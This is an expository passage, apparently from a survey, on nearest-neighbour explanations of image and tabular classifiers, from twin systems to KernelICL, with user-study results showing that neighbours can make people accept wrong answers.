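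The formula has to be local because a feature's effect can change from one query to another. After someone stops drinking, the reading first rises and then falls. A straight line fitted to the whole curve might be almost flat, so time would seem to hardly matter. A line fitted near the query has roughly the slope of the curve at that point.

One of the three published examples is a man who drank nothing. In the local formula, only the amount of alcohol mattered, so the program correctly ignored the differences in weight and time between him and his neighbour. In another example, the network predicted a reading of 12 for a man of 85 kg, and the program showed a neighbour of 80 kg who had drunk the same amount and had a reading of 14. The accompanying text attributed the gap to the neighbour's lower weight.

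The remaining example is less convincing. The man in the query weighed 79 kg and had a predicted reading of 26, while the man in the past case weighed 70 kg and had a reading of 21. The explanation attributed the lower reading to slightly less alcohol and a longer time spent drinking. It did not mention the 9 kg difference in weight, although a lighter man should have a higher reading, and the other example had used a difference of 5 kg to explain a gap of 2 points. The local formula may have given weight a very small coefficient here, but a reader cannot tell. Nugent and Cunningham themselves judged all three explanations convincing and did not test them on users.

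### Twin systems

Kenny and Keane developed this idea for modern networks in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning* (2019). A *twin system* pairs a network with a k-NN program that uses the same data and takes its feature weights from the network. *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (2019) describes using the network for accurate predictions and the k-NN program to explain them. According to the survey *How Case Based Reasoning Explained Neural Networks* (2019), a group at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology was already working on such pairs around 1999.

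Kenny and Keane's main contribution was a new way of describing the cases. The layers of an image network turn the pixels into a list of numbers called *activations*, each of which responds to some pattern in the image. In the simplest networks, the last layer multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each class. The *contribution* of an activation is that product:

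contribution = activation × weight

In an invented example with two activations, one responds to a gap at the top of a handwritten digit and has a weight of 3.0 in the score for "4". The other responds to thick strokes and has a weight of 0.1.

| Image | Activations | Contributions | Score for "4" | Distance by activations | Distance by contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 2.0 and 5.0 | 6.0 and 0.5 | 6.5 | – | – |
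| Past image A | 2.1 and 1.0 | 6.3 and 0.1 | 6.4 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Past image B | 0.5 and 5.0 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

B is the nearest neighbour by activations because its strokes are as thick as the query's. But thickness has almost no effect on the score, and the network gives B a much lower score than the query. The nearest neighbour by contributions is A, which got nearly the same score as the query for nearly the same reason. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) notes that most other methods that explain a network with examples use activations to find them.

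When several layers separate the activations from the score, no single weight connects them, so Kenny and Keane estimate the contributions by passing the score back through the layers, as Bley and colleagues did with their rewritten k-NN classifier. Of the three techniques Kenny and Keane tried, DeepLIFT worked best. Computing all the contributions for 60,000 small colour photographs took less than two hours on a laptop and needs to be done only once.

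### How closely the twin follows the network

Kenny and Keane measured how closely a twin matches its network by counting how often the two predicted the same class for new cases. They also tested Nugent and Cunningham's approach, using more recent software for the local formula.

| Data | Unweighted k-NN | Nugent and Cunningham's weights | Contributions (DeepLIFT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions in the game Connect-4 | 81.2% | 83.4% | 100% |
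| Nursery-school applications | 79.0% | 87.8% | 100% |
| Breast cancer | 89.5% | 93.0% | 98.3% |
| Average of seven tables of data | 91.1% | 93.3% | 99.0% |
| Average of five tests on images | 84.9% | not tested | 99.6% |

For the images, the unweighted k-NN program searched by activations. Searching by contributions imitated the network clearly better, but the figures near 100 per cent overstate the agreement, because before the test Kenny and Keane removed every past case that the network had misclassified. Leaving those cases in lowered the agreement but hardly changed the ranking of the methods.

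Another reason for caution is that, with more than two classes, the program calculates a case's contributions to whichever class the network predicts for it. Each case's description therefore already depends on the answer the twin is supposed to reproduce, which probably makes agreement easier. On the four tables with two classes, where this does not happen, contributions still raised the average agreement from 94.7 to 98.3 per cent.

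Two models can give the same answers for different reasons, so high agreement is weaker evidence that the twin has captured the network's decision-making than *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* claims. The explanation is faithful in showing neighbours that resemble the query in the patterns that raised the network's score, but the network did not compute its answer from those neighbours. Training on thousands of images set its weights, and the three shown may have mattered no more than the rest. Kenny and Keane describe their approach as much closer to justification than to transparency.

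In one of their examples, the network misclassified a handwritten 6 as a 0, and the twin found three neighbours, all zeros that looked rather like sixes. Kenny and Keane say that these neighbours make the mistake look reasonable. That is useful to an engineer who already knows about the mistake and wants to understand it, but it might persuade someone to accept a wrong answer when they are trying to check it.

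### Letting the neighbours vote

If a classifier predicts directly from the neighbours, the explanation is again built in. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) built such a classifier from ResNet-50, a widely used image network. They used as an embedding the 2,048 numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. Their program finds the 20 training images nearest to the query in this embedding and predicts their most common class.

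| Test images | Network | Vote of 20 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday objects and animals | 76.1% | 74.8% |
| Birds of 200 species | 85.8% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet photographs with a patch designed to make the network answer "toaster" | 55.0% | 59.3% |
| Black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet classes | 24.1% | 24.7% |

Voting therefore reduced accuracy only slightly on ordinary photographs, and it helped with the doctored ones. Because the loss is so small, voting seems a better starting point than a twin system for anyone who needs to show what decided the answer.

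The embedding is still opaque. In one case the program classified an ibex, a wild goat, as a parachute. The neighbours were parachutes against a cloudy blue sky, like the sky behind the ibex. A user can guess from the pictures that the background caused the error, but cannot confirm it from the embedding, because its 2,048 numbers have no labels.

A display can also leave out much of the vote. Nguyen and colleagues showed participants at most five of the 20 neighbours, all from the winning class. If eight neighbours voted for one species and the remaining 12 were split among several others, the user would see five of those eight, none of the other 12 and a confidence of 40 per cent.

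### Making errors look less wrong

The first experiments on twin systems used handwritten digits. In *Play MNIST For Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) ran two experiments in which a total of 349 people judged how correct a network's answers were. Some participants also saw neighbours from a twin system with each answer. In both experiments, these participants judged the network's errors to be more correct than the other participants did.

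In similar experiments that Kenny, Ford and two colleagues published in 2021, people still recognised the network's errors as errors, and neighbours did not change how they judged right answers. Neighbours did make wrong answers seem more correct, although they arguably also taught people that a badly written 6 can resemble a 0. People also trusted the network less as its share of wrong answers rose above 4 per cent.

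Nearly everyone can read digits, so the participants hardly needed help. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) therefore showed 96 English speakers both ordinary digits and digits in Kannada, a southern Indian script that the participants did not know. Each person rated 21 answers in each script, 12 correct and 9 wrong, and saw three neighbours with every answer. Before starting each script, they also saw an average image of each of its digits.

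| Rating or result | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of right answers (1 to 5) | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Correctness of wrong answers (1 to 5) | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Right answers that people identified as right | nearly 100% | 90% |
| Wrong answers that people identified as wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Helpfulness of the neighbours for wrong answers (1 to 5) | 3.49 | 3.71 |

People rated the wrong answers for Kannada digits slightly above the midpoint of the scale, so on average they leaned towards accepting them. They spent about 15 seconds on each of these errors, the same as on errors with familiar digits. They found the neighbours at least as helpful as with familiar digits, although they missed more than half of the errors. Someone who cannot read a script does not know how much a digit can vary before it becomes a different one, and three similar examples of a single digit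 do not show that limit.

Ford and Keane conclude that the neighbours did not help people to spot errors in the unfamiliar script. But everyone in their experiment saw neighbours, so the results cannot show whether people would have found fewer errors, or more, without them. The results do show that neighbours do not make up for a lack of expertise, which matters because people who lack expertise need explanations most.

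### Predicting what a classifier will answer

An explanation might also help people anticipate a model's mistakes. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, tested this with a program that decided whether a photograph was about baseball. Each of the 149 participants went through three blocks of 20 photographs. For each photograph, they first said whether it was about baseball, then predicted the program's answer, and then learned what the program had answered. One group saw only the photographs. In the second and third blocks, the other group also saw each photograph's four nearest neighbours, which could belong to either class.

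| Correct predictions out of 20 | Photograph only | With neighbours from the second block on |
|---|---|---|
| First block | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| Second block | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Third block | 12.8 | 14.3 |

The neighbours helped, and the difference in the last block is too large to be due to chance. But the program classified 14 photographs correctly in every block, so someone who could recognise baseball and always predicted that the program would be right would have scored 14. After 40 photographs with neighbours, people did barely better than this. They were more accurate than the other group but slightly less confident.

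People clearly used the neighbours. They gained most on photographs whose neighbours mostly belonged to the class the program chose, and did worse than the other group when few of them did. Reasoning this way is right if the neighbours are a good guide to the program, but here they were only a rough one. Glasgow and colleagues had compressed 4,096 numbers per photograph into a two-dimensional map and picked the neighbours from the map, whereas the program made its decision by applying a collection of decision trees to all 4,096 numbers. Glasgow and colleagues had also chosen many photographs whose neighbours belonged to the other class, so these results may not carry over to a typical set of images.

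Participants unexpectedly became worse at classifying the photographs themselves once they saw neighbours. People who saw only the photographs correctly judged whether they were about baseball 98 per cent of the time. The others did equally well in the first block, but fell to 92 and 93 per cent once they saw neighbours. For one photograph, 99 per cent of those who saw only the photographs gave the right class, compared with 56 per cent of those shown neighbours. Seeing the neighbours apparently changed what people saw in a photograph they could otherwise have classified easily. A doctor who looks at a scan together with its neighbours might be influenced in the same way, so it would be safer to record the doctor's own opinion first.

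### Birds that look alike

In a 2021 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, with about 30 people for each method, neighbours helped people judge a network's answers on ImageNet more than heat maps did. Heat maps colour the parts of an image that most influenced the network. The larger 2022 study was less favourable to neighbours.

The study had 709 participants, about 60 for each combination of method and image collection. Each participant saw 30 images with the classifier's answer and its confidence, and decided whether to accept the answer. About half of the answers were wrong. One group saw nothing else, and another also saw up to five neighbours from the 20-neighbour vote.

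Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen also tested two classifiers that compare parts of images. These divide an image into 49 patches and find the patches that match best between the query and each of its 50 nearest neighbours. They re-order the neighbours by their five best matches and let the top 20 vote. The user sees up to five neighbours with the matching patches marked. For the birds, the results for the better of these two classifiers were as follows:

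| What people saw | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers accepted | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | 41% | 90% | 65.5% |
| Neighbours from the predicted species | 33% | about 96% | 64.8% |
| Neighbours with matching patches marked | 53% | 86% | 69.7% |

(The 96 per cent follows from the other two figures in its row if exactly half of the answers were wrong.)

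The plain neighbours made people more willing to accept the program's answers, right or wrong. In one case the program misidentified a bird as an olive-sided flycatcher, and all four people who saw the plain neighbours accepted the answer, while all three who saw marked patches rejected it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the patch method gave people more grounds for doubt because its neighbours were more varied and some of the marked patches were visibly uninformative, such as pieces of background.

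On ImageNet, people who saw no explanation were correct most often, in 81.6 per cent of decisions, compared with 75.8 per cent for those who saw plain neighbours. Most people can recognise an object like a toaster without help, so the neighbours could confuse them but not help them. Marking the patches made no significant difference.

However, the groups saw different images and judged the answers of different classifiers. A classifier that votes over similar images tends to go wrong when the query resembles another class, so its errors may be harder to spot whatever the display shows. Some of the 8-point gap in rejected bird errors could therefore come from the kind of errors each group saw. The evidence for marking patches is better, because Nguyen and colleagues also showed the same kind of neighbours with the marks hidden. On the birds, showing the marks raised the share of correct decisions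 by about 4 percentage points.

They also calculated how accurate the results would be if a classifier handled the images it was confident about and people decided the rest. For ImageNet, this improved on the 20-neighbour vote alone by 1.3 percentage points, about half the gain from combining the network with people who saw no neighbours. For birds, adding people who saw neighbours lowered accuracy by 0.7 points.

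### One neighbour from each likely species

If neighbours from the predicted class make people too trusting, the obvious remedy is to include neighbours from other classes. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) took the species that a network ranked as most likely and found the query's nearest neighbour in each.

They first used these neighbours to improve the classifier. A second network, trained to predict whether two photographs show the same species, compares the query with each neighbour. The program multiplies the resulting score by the first network's confidence in the neighbour's species. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first network's confidence is 50 per cent for the Caspian tern and 30 per cent for the elegant tern, and the comparison scores are 0.3 and 0.8. The products are 0.15 and 0.24, so the answer changes to the elegant tern. On the bird images, this method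 raised the best network's accuracy from 85.8 to 88.6 per cent but made classification about seven times slower. The neighbours here do affect the answer, though they do not show how the first network computed its confidences.

The experiment with people used answers from this improved classifier, half of which were wrong. One group of 33 people saw five neighbours from the predicted species, and another group of 27 saw one neighbour from each of the five most likely species.

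| Result | Five from the predicted species | One from each of five species |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 22.3% | 49.3% |
| Right answers accepted | 91.0% | 79.8% |
| Correct decisions in the experiment | 54.6% | 64.6% |
| Correct decisions if 11.4% of answers were wrong | 83% | 76% |

This is the clearest comparison of the two kinds of neighbours, because both groups judged the same classifier and saw the same number of pictures. When the neighbours came only from the predicted species, people accepted more than three quarters of the classifier's errors. A photograph of an elegant tern that the classifier mistakes for a Caspian tern probably looks like some Caspian terns. A search for the closest ones will find those, and a person who has never heard of the elegant tern has no reason to reject the prediction. The search collects the best evidence for the prediction whether or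 not the prediction is right. Neighbours from other species let people compare the prediction with alternatives.

The last row of the table applies the same rates to the classifier's actual error rate of 11.4 per cent. This reverses the ranking, because the contrasting neighbours also made people reject more right answers, and right answers are far more common. Accepting every answer would do better still, with 89 per cent of decisions correct. These figures are rough, since people might behave differently if errors were rarer. On these rates, contrasting neighbours would produce more correct decisions only if at least 29 per cent of the answers were wrong. At the actual error rate, they would be worth using if missing an error did more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right answer, which is easily true of a missed tumour but probably not of a mislabelled holiday photograph.

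### Typical examples instead of close ones

Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, used the Kannada digits again. They still showed people images from the predicted class, but chose ones that were typical of that digit, even if others were closer to the query. The a fortiori cases from the Dublin pubs also differed from the nearest neighbour, but they were meant to make the prediction more convincing.

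The program starts by finding out which parts of each digit matter to the network. For 1,000 images of the digit, it applies LIME, a popular method that, like Nugent and Cunningham's, fits a simple model around a single query. It keeps the areas that come up repeatedly, and then checks that blanking out each area lowers the network's confidence across many images. After removing near-duplicates, it has up to seven areas per digit. It also builds a *prototype*, an image in which every pixel has the median value of that pixel across all images of the digit. Each candidate then gets a score:

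score = the sum, over the areas, of the squared pixel differences between the candidate and the prototype

The three candidates with the lowest scores become the explanation. The query determines which digit's prototype the program uses and can influence the list of candidates, but it does not appear in this formula, so it has no further effect on their ranking. If the list is long, everyone whose image the network classifies as a 4 could see nearly the same three fours. These images are only loosely "neighbours", and they are even less of a record of the network's decision than a twin system's neighbours are.

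On average across 100 test images, the new examples were farther from the query than the twin system's neighbours were (6.87 units compared with 4.92) but closer to the prototype (4.14 compared with 5.55).

The 98 participants, all native English speakers, each judged 36 answers, half of them wrong. Ford and Keane had picked six digits that the network often confused. One group saw three neighbours from a twin system and the other saw three typical examples.

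| Measure | Twin system's neighbours | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of wrong answers (1 to 5) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Correctness of right answers (1 to 5) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Share of answers judged correctly | 65% | 70% |
| Share of answers judged incorrectly | 21% | 17% |
| Time per answer | 15.7 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

Typical examples made people more critical of wrong answers without making them doubt right ones. This is a better result than with the birds, where people who caught more errors also rejected more right answers. The examples probably helped because a correctly classified digit usually resembles them and a misclassified one often does not, and people can see the mismatch even if they cannot read the script. People should also doubt a correctly classified digit if it is badly written and looks unlike the examples, so the method may work less well where classes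 vary more. Kannada digits are neat, centred images, whereas the median of 1,000 photographs of dogs would be a blur. Ford and Keane expect the method to be less effective on natural images for this reason.

The improvement is also modest. The difference of 0.34 points is a little over half the typical spread between participants, and people still rated the wrong answers nearly halfway up the scale. Like the earlier Kannada experiment, this one had no group without examples, so it shows that typical examples are better than close ones but not that they are better than none.

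Trust, satisfaction and ratings of how helpful the examples were did not differ significantly between the groups. Both groups found the examples more helpful when the network was right (about 4.4) than when it was wrong (about 3.2). Ford and Keane suggest that the lack of a difference in trust may be good, because people were better at judging the answers without relying more on a system they did not understand. A developer who used the helpfulness ratings to choose between the two displays would have had no reason to pick the one that helped users find more errors.

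## Models for tables that average past outcomes by learned similarity

The image classifier lost little accuracy when it let the neighbours vote, because its network had already placed similar photographs close together. For a long time there was no equivalent network for tables of ordinary records, such as patients or house sales, and plain k-NN did poorly on them. The usual choice was *boosted trees*, a sum of many small decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of the ones before it. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the best-known programs of this kind. Neighbour methods have since caught up by using a network to measure similarity. Some still predict by averaging past outcomes, but it is now harder to explain why particular past cases count as similar.

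### ModernNCA: an average over the whole file

Ye, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Nearest Neighbor for Tabular Data*, updated neighbourhood components analysis, the 2004 method that fits a distance by letting each wine draw a neighbour at random. Their version, ModernNCA, uses a neural network to turn each case into an embedding and measures the straight-line distance d between embeddings. The prediction is

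ŷ = Σ exp(−dᵢ) yᵢ ÷ Σ exp(−dᵢ)

where both sums run over every past case. If the distances of the five flats (0.5, 1.0, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0) were distances between embeddings, sale A would get 49 per cent of the weight and sale E 4 per cent, and the estimate would be about €302,000. There is no k, and no sale drops out completely.

To train the network, the program predicts each past case from the others and adjusts the network to reduce the error. Comparing every case with the whole file is slow, so at each step the program compares a batch of cases with a random part of the file. Using 30 to 50 per cent of the file at each step also gave more accurate predictions than using all of it.

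Ye and colleagues made much of their progress through small changes to the old method, before adding any deep layers. They let the embedding have more dimensions than the data, switched to the standard training procedure for neural networks, and predicted with the weighted average instead of an ordinary k-NN vote. On 27 classification data sets, these changes and one other improved the method's average rank among six models from 4.4 to 2.96, slightly ahead of an ordinary neural network at 3.0.

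### TabR: neighbours as input to a network

Gorishniy, Rubachev and colleagues (2023), in *TabR*, had already put a neighbour search inside a network. TabR finds the 96 past cases whose embeddings are closest to the query's and weights them by distance. Each case contributes its outcome plus a correction that a small network calculates from the difference between the two embeddings. An estate agent reasons similarly when the home in sale C sold for €370,000 but was 16 square metres larger, so the sale should count as perhaps €320,000 here. When Gorishniy and colleagues removed the part of the correction that adjusts the outcome, the error on diamond prices rose from 0.133 to 0.364.

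TabR then adds the weighted total to the query's embedding and passes the sum through further layers to compute the prediction. The neighbours therefore influence the prediction, but averaging their outcomes does not reproduce it.

The weights TabR gives to past cases can still help a developer find problems in the data. On a data set of Facebook comments, TabR was implausibly accurate, and Gorishniy and colleagues noticed that it often put unusually large weight on a single past case. Many of the test cases turned out to have near-copies among the past cases. The other models had benefited much less from the copies and showed no such sign of them.

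### Against boosted trees, and against pretrained models

Both papers counted how often the new model was clearly better or clearly worse than its rivals:

| Comparison | Data sets | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernNCA and plain k-NN | 300 | 79% | 7% | 14% |
| ModernNCA and XGBoost | 300 | 49% | 19% | 32% |
| ModernNCA and CatBoost | 300 | 38% | 27% | 35% |
| ModernNCA and TabR | 300 | 41% | 36% | 23% |
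| TabR and XGBoost | 43 | 60% | 33% | 7% |
| TabR and CatBoost | 43 | 53% | 30% | 16% |

These are the developers' own tests, but *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) independently compared 16 models, including ModernNCA, on 51 data sets. The best deep models equalled or beat boosted trees when the analyst tuned each model and averaged several versions of it, but on small data sets a newer kind of model did better than both.

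A *tabular foundation model* is a large network that its developers have trained in advance on a huge number of tables, most of them artificial. The user gives it a whole file of past cases together with the query, and it predicts the outcome without any further training. TabPFN and TabICL are the main examples. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, compared the various approaches on four collections of classification data:

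| Accuracy | CC-18 | TabArena-Lite | TALENT | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 (foundation model) | 87.2% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 83.9% |
| CatBoost | 84.9% | 86.6% | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| ModernNCA | 84.3% | 86.2% | 79.8% | 81.9% |
| TabR | 84.0% | 85.5% | 79.7% | 79.8% |

ModernNCA is within a percentage point of CatBoost everywhere, and TabICLv2 leads both. But Eisenberg and colleagues limited each file to 1,600 past cases, which favours foundation models. *Beyond IID* (2026) tested 11 models, not including ModernNCA or TabR, on 142 data sets of up to a million rows. Foundation models matched or beat the others on files of up to 100,000 rows. Boosted trees and networks trained on the file itself still led on larger files and on predictions for groups with no past cases, such as a new hospital.

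An analyst with a few thousand records would therefore now probably start with a foundation model, which shows no past cases at all.

### KernelICL, step by step

Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replaced the last layer of TabICL with an explicit average of past outcomes. Their model, KernelICL, works as follows:

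1. The network goes through the table column by column and re-expresses each value in the light of how that feature is distributed among the past cases.
2. It combines the values in each row into a single list of numbers.
3. It adds the known outcome to the list of each past case. Every row then draws on these labelled cases, and the result is an embedding of 512 numbers.
4. It puts the past cases through step 3 a second time without their outcomes attached, as if they were queries. TabICL itself treats past cases and queries differently, so that a patient in the file and an identical new patient would get different embeddings. After the second pass they get the same one.
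5. It multiplies each embedding by a fixed table of learned numbers, which gives the coordinates for measuring similarity.
6. The program turns the similarities into weights and averages the past outcomes.

Miftachov and colleagues tried three rules for the last step. The *Gaussian* rule gives a past case at distance d a weight proportional to exp(−γd²), where a larger γ concentrates the weight on the closest cases. The *dot-product* rule gives more weight to cases whose lists of numbers point in a direction closer to the query's. The third rule is ordinary k-NN.

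Further training on 320,000 artificial tables adapted the network to its new last layer. For a new table, the program only has to choose γ for the Gaussian rule or k for the k-NN rule, which it does by cross-validation. The k-NN rule provides no gradient for training, so the k-NN version uses the embedding trained with the Gaussian rule.

Replacing the last layer with a vote among nearest neighbours would work better for some networks than for others. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested a vote among the five nearest neighbours in the final embeddings of two foundation models. With TabICLv2, the vote was 85.6 per cent accurate, compared with 86.4 per cent for the model itself. With TabPFNv2, it was 54.7 per cent accurate, compared with 85.4 per cent for the model. In *Localized TabICLv2* (2026), a network given retrieved neighbours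 beat a majority vote of the same neighbours on 37 of 38 data sets.

### Four levels of transparency

Miftachov and colleagues grade models by how much structure the prediction has:

| Level | What the model guarantees | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0, opaque | Nothing about the form of the prediction | TabICL |
| 1, weighted average | The prediction is a weighted average of past outcomes | SoftKNN-ICL, an earlier model |
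| 2, shared space | The model also embeds the query and the past cases in the same way | KernelICL with the dot product |
| 3, distance only | The weight also depends only on the distance between the two embeddings | KernelICL with the Gaussian or k-NN rule, ModernNCA, plain k-NN |

TabR would be at level 0, since its last layers can use the neighbours in any way. Moving from level 1 to level 2 did not reduce accuracy. With the Gaussian rule, embedding queries and past cases in the same way raised accuracy from 82.44 to 82.87 per cent and concentrated the weights on fewer cases.

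The top level includes both KernelICL and k-NN on raw features. In k-NN on raw features, the distance is a sum that a person can check term by term, while in KernelICL it depends on every layer of a deep network. Miftachov and colleagues record this difference on a second scale, which rates how far a model adapts to the data, but they present that scale as a measure of flexibility. For someone who wants to know why a past case counts as similar, this difference matters more than the step from level 2 to level 3.

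### How many cases carry the weight

A weighted average over 10,000 past cases is exact, but nobody can read it. Miftachov and colleagues measure this with the *perplexity* of the weights:

perplexity = exp(−Σ wᵢ ln wᵢ)

Equal weights on three sales give exp(ln 3) = 3. The inverse-distance weights from the flat example, 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, give

exp(0.320 + 0.358 + 0.278) = exp(0.956) = 2.6

so this list is about as concentrated as an equal vote of 2.6 sales. To compare files of different sizes, Miftachov and colleagues divide the perplexity by the number of past cases and call the result the relative perplexity.

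Even when the perplexity is low, a short list of past cases can leave out much of the total weight. Suppose one past case has half the weight and 500 others have 0.1 per cent each. The perplexity is about 45, but the 45 heaviest cases hold only 54 per cent of the weight. A display should therefore also state the visible cases' share of the total weight.

### The price of a short list

Miftachov and colleagues tested KernelICL on 55 data sets with two classes:

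| Model | Average accuracy | Relative perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| TabICL, average of 32 runs | 83.33% | – |
| TabICL, single run | 83.05% | – |
| TabICL, adjusted like KernelICL but with an opaque last layer | 82.91% | – |
| KernelICL, dot product | 82.88% | 28.8% |
| KernelICL, Gaussian | 82.87% | 28.6% |
| KernelICL, k-NN with k chosen by cross-validation | 82.79% | 11.9% |
| KernelICL, k-NN with k = 5 | 81.28% | 0.28% |
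| ModernNCA | 81.48% | – |
| CatBoost | 81.47% | – |

The fairest comparison is with the third row, which differs from KernelICL only in the last layer. Turning the prediction into a weighted average cost at most 0.12 percentage points. (CatBoost ran on its default settings and ModernNCA trained only briefly, so both might do better with more effort.)

But the most accurate versions spread the weight over many past cases. In a file of 1,000 cases, a relative perplexity of 28.6 per cent corresponds to 286 equally weighted cases, and 11.9 per cent to 119, and few people would read either list. Fixing k at 5 gives a list that fits on a screen, but lowers accuracy by 1.5 points, to about the level of boosted trees.

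Eisenberg and colleagues found that KernelICL with 20 neighbours was about as accurate as CatBoost on three of their four collections and 2.4 points worse on CC-18. Using a short list of neighbours thus loses most of the foundation model's advantage, although the result is still much better than plain k-NN. Miftachov and colleagues found that, at similar perplexities, k-NN was about five points more accurate in the learned embedding than on the original features.

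### What decides the weights

The claim that KernelICL shows what it computed is correct for the last step, because anyone can multiply each past outcome by its weight and add the results to get the prediction. The weights are harder to check because they are computed from embeddings of 512 numbers, none of which has a name.

An example from TabR shows how hard it can be to find out why two cases are close. On a set of weather records, an early version of the model gave about a quarter of the weight to places within 200 kilometres of the query. This was sensible, but the data it was given contained no coordinates. The network had inferred which places were close together from the other features, and Gorishniy and colleagues found this out only because they could recover the coordinates from the original file. If they had not thought of geography, or had no such file, they would have had a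 list of good neighbours without knowing what the neighbours had in common.

Known outcomes also affect the weights. In ModernNCA they do so only during training, because the trained network computes each embedding from the case's features alone. In KernelICL they enter at step 3, every time someone uses the model. Suppose a past patient given a weight of 0.10 in a prediction was mistakenly recorded as diabetic. In plain k-NN or a trained ModernNCA, correcting the record lowers the predicted probability by exactly 0.10. In KernelICL, the correction also changes the embeddings and therefore all the weights, so the probability can fall by more or less than 0.10. KernelICL's weights therefore show exactly how one prediction was calculated, but not how it would change if a past outcome were different.

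When KernelICL puts a past case through step 3 a second time, the labelled cases it uses include that same case. The case's position can therefore depend on its own outcome, which is not known for a new patient. Eisenberg and colleagues avoid this in their own model by splitting the file into five parts and embedding each part using only the outcomes in the other four.

The study by Biloš and colleagues suggests a further reason for caution. They averaged the TabICLv2 embeddings of all past cases in each class and assigned every query to the class with the nearest average. This method was 85.4 per cent accurate, almost the same as a vote of the five nearest cases. The network apparently separates the classes so thoroughly that it hardly matters which members of a class are closest to the query. The neighbours shown to a user may then be little more than cases for which the network predicts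 the same class. If so, their agreement with the prediction is weak evidence that the prediction is correct.

Hubs remain a problem too. When Biloš and colleagues reversed the outcomes of the past cases that were closest on average to all the others, accuracy fell by 3.3 points for TabICLv2 and 3.7 points for TabPFNv2.

### RowNet: comparable flats in Bishkek

*RowNet* (Rakhymbekov and Muhametjanova, 2026) uses a similarity that is easier to read, at least at first. It predicts the price per square metre of a property in Bishkek, Kyrgyzstan, from 7,128 past listings. It compares the property with each listing feature by feature, recording whether categories such as the district match and how close the numbers are. It multiplies each comparison by a learned weight, adds up the results for each listing and converts the totals into shares. Its first estimate is the average of the past prices,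 weighted by these shares. An estate agent could print the learned weights and see why one listing counted for more than another, much as in the wine example with one weight per feature.

The second stage is less transparent. RowNet also compares each listing's price with the first estimate. If that estimate is $1,000 per square metre, a listing at $1,000 scores 1 on one of the two new comparisons, and a listing at $1,500 scores 0.67. This is meant to exclude listings that look similar but belong to a different part of the market. But it also means that the comparable flats may have similar prices partly because the model favoured prices near its first estimate. An agent who took a narrow range of prices as a sign of a reliable valuation could be misled.

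RowNet repeats the second stage with eight different sets of weights, combines the eight estimates and adds a correction from small neural networks. The correction can take the result outside the range of past prices, which an average alone cannot do. Rakhymbekov and Muhametjanova say that users can inspect the weights, but that "this does not make the model fully interpretable", because the learned weights and the corrections need separate analysis.

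An untrained similarity on the original values had an average error of 14.76 per cent. The paper gives RowNet's error in a public competition as 7.44 per cent in some passages and 8.11 per cent in others, and lists 8.33 per cent for XGBoost without reporting its settings. Learning the similarity clearly reduced the error, but RowNet's lead over boosted trees is uncertain. Rakhymbekov and Muhametjanova did not report the error of the first stage alone, so the paper does not show how accurate the readable part is.

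### A formula for each query

None of these averages shows how much each feature contributed to the prediction. TICL³, which Eisenberg and colleagues introduced, does this by fitting a formula to the neighbours. It first fits one linear formula to TabICLv2's predictions for the whole file. For each query, it then finds the 400 past cases with the most similar embeddings and fits a second linear formula to the first formula's errors on them, giving closer cases more weight. The prediction is the sum of the two formulas. For the flat, TICL³ might show that floor area raised the score for a quick sale by 0.05 and the short walk raised it by 0.20. These contributions, plus a baseline, add up exactly to the score.

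Across 386 tests, TICL³ was on average 1.1 percentage points less accurate than TabICLv2, and it beat CatBoost in 266 of the tests. Eisenberg and colleagues also tested it on artificial data where they knew which features determined the outcome. It identified those features only moderately well, with an average score of 0.54 out of a perfect 1, though this was still the best average among the four interpretable models they compared.

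The formula also depends on the embedding. Eisenberg and colleagues point out that the contributions do not explain why the model retrieved those 400 cases, and that a feature with a coefficient of zero may still have influenced which cases were retrieved. The formula is fitted to the foundation model's predictions for the past cases, so showing a user their actual outcomes would not explain the score.

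### The same patients under a plain distance

Miftachov and colleagues compared the two kinds of distance on the Pima diabetes data, which has eight features per patient. With k = 5, KernelICL classified 116 of 154 test patients correctly, and k-NN on standardised features 106. They also measured how far the neighbours were from the patient on each feature, relative to the average over all eight:

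| Feature | Plain distance | KernelICL |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 1.21 | 0.59 |
| Body mass index | 1.17 | 0.81 |
| Age | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Insulin | 0.71 | 1.11 |
| Skin thickness | 0.71 | 1.18 |

On average over all the test patients, KernelICL's neighbours resemble the patient most in glucose and body mass index, which is reassuring because these are the main risk factors in the medical literature. But a doctor may doubt a single neighbour. With the plain distance, the doctor can calculate how much each feature contributed. With KernelICL, the doctor can see, for example, that the neighbour has similar glucose and very different insulin, but not whether insulin had no effect in the network or the difference was offset by something else.

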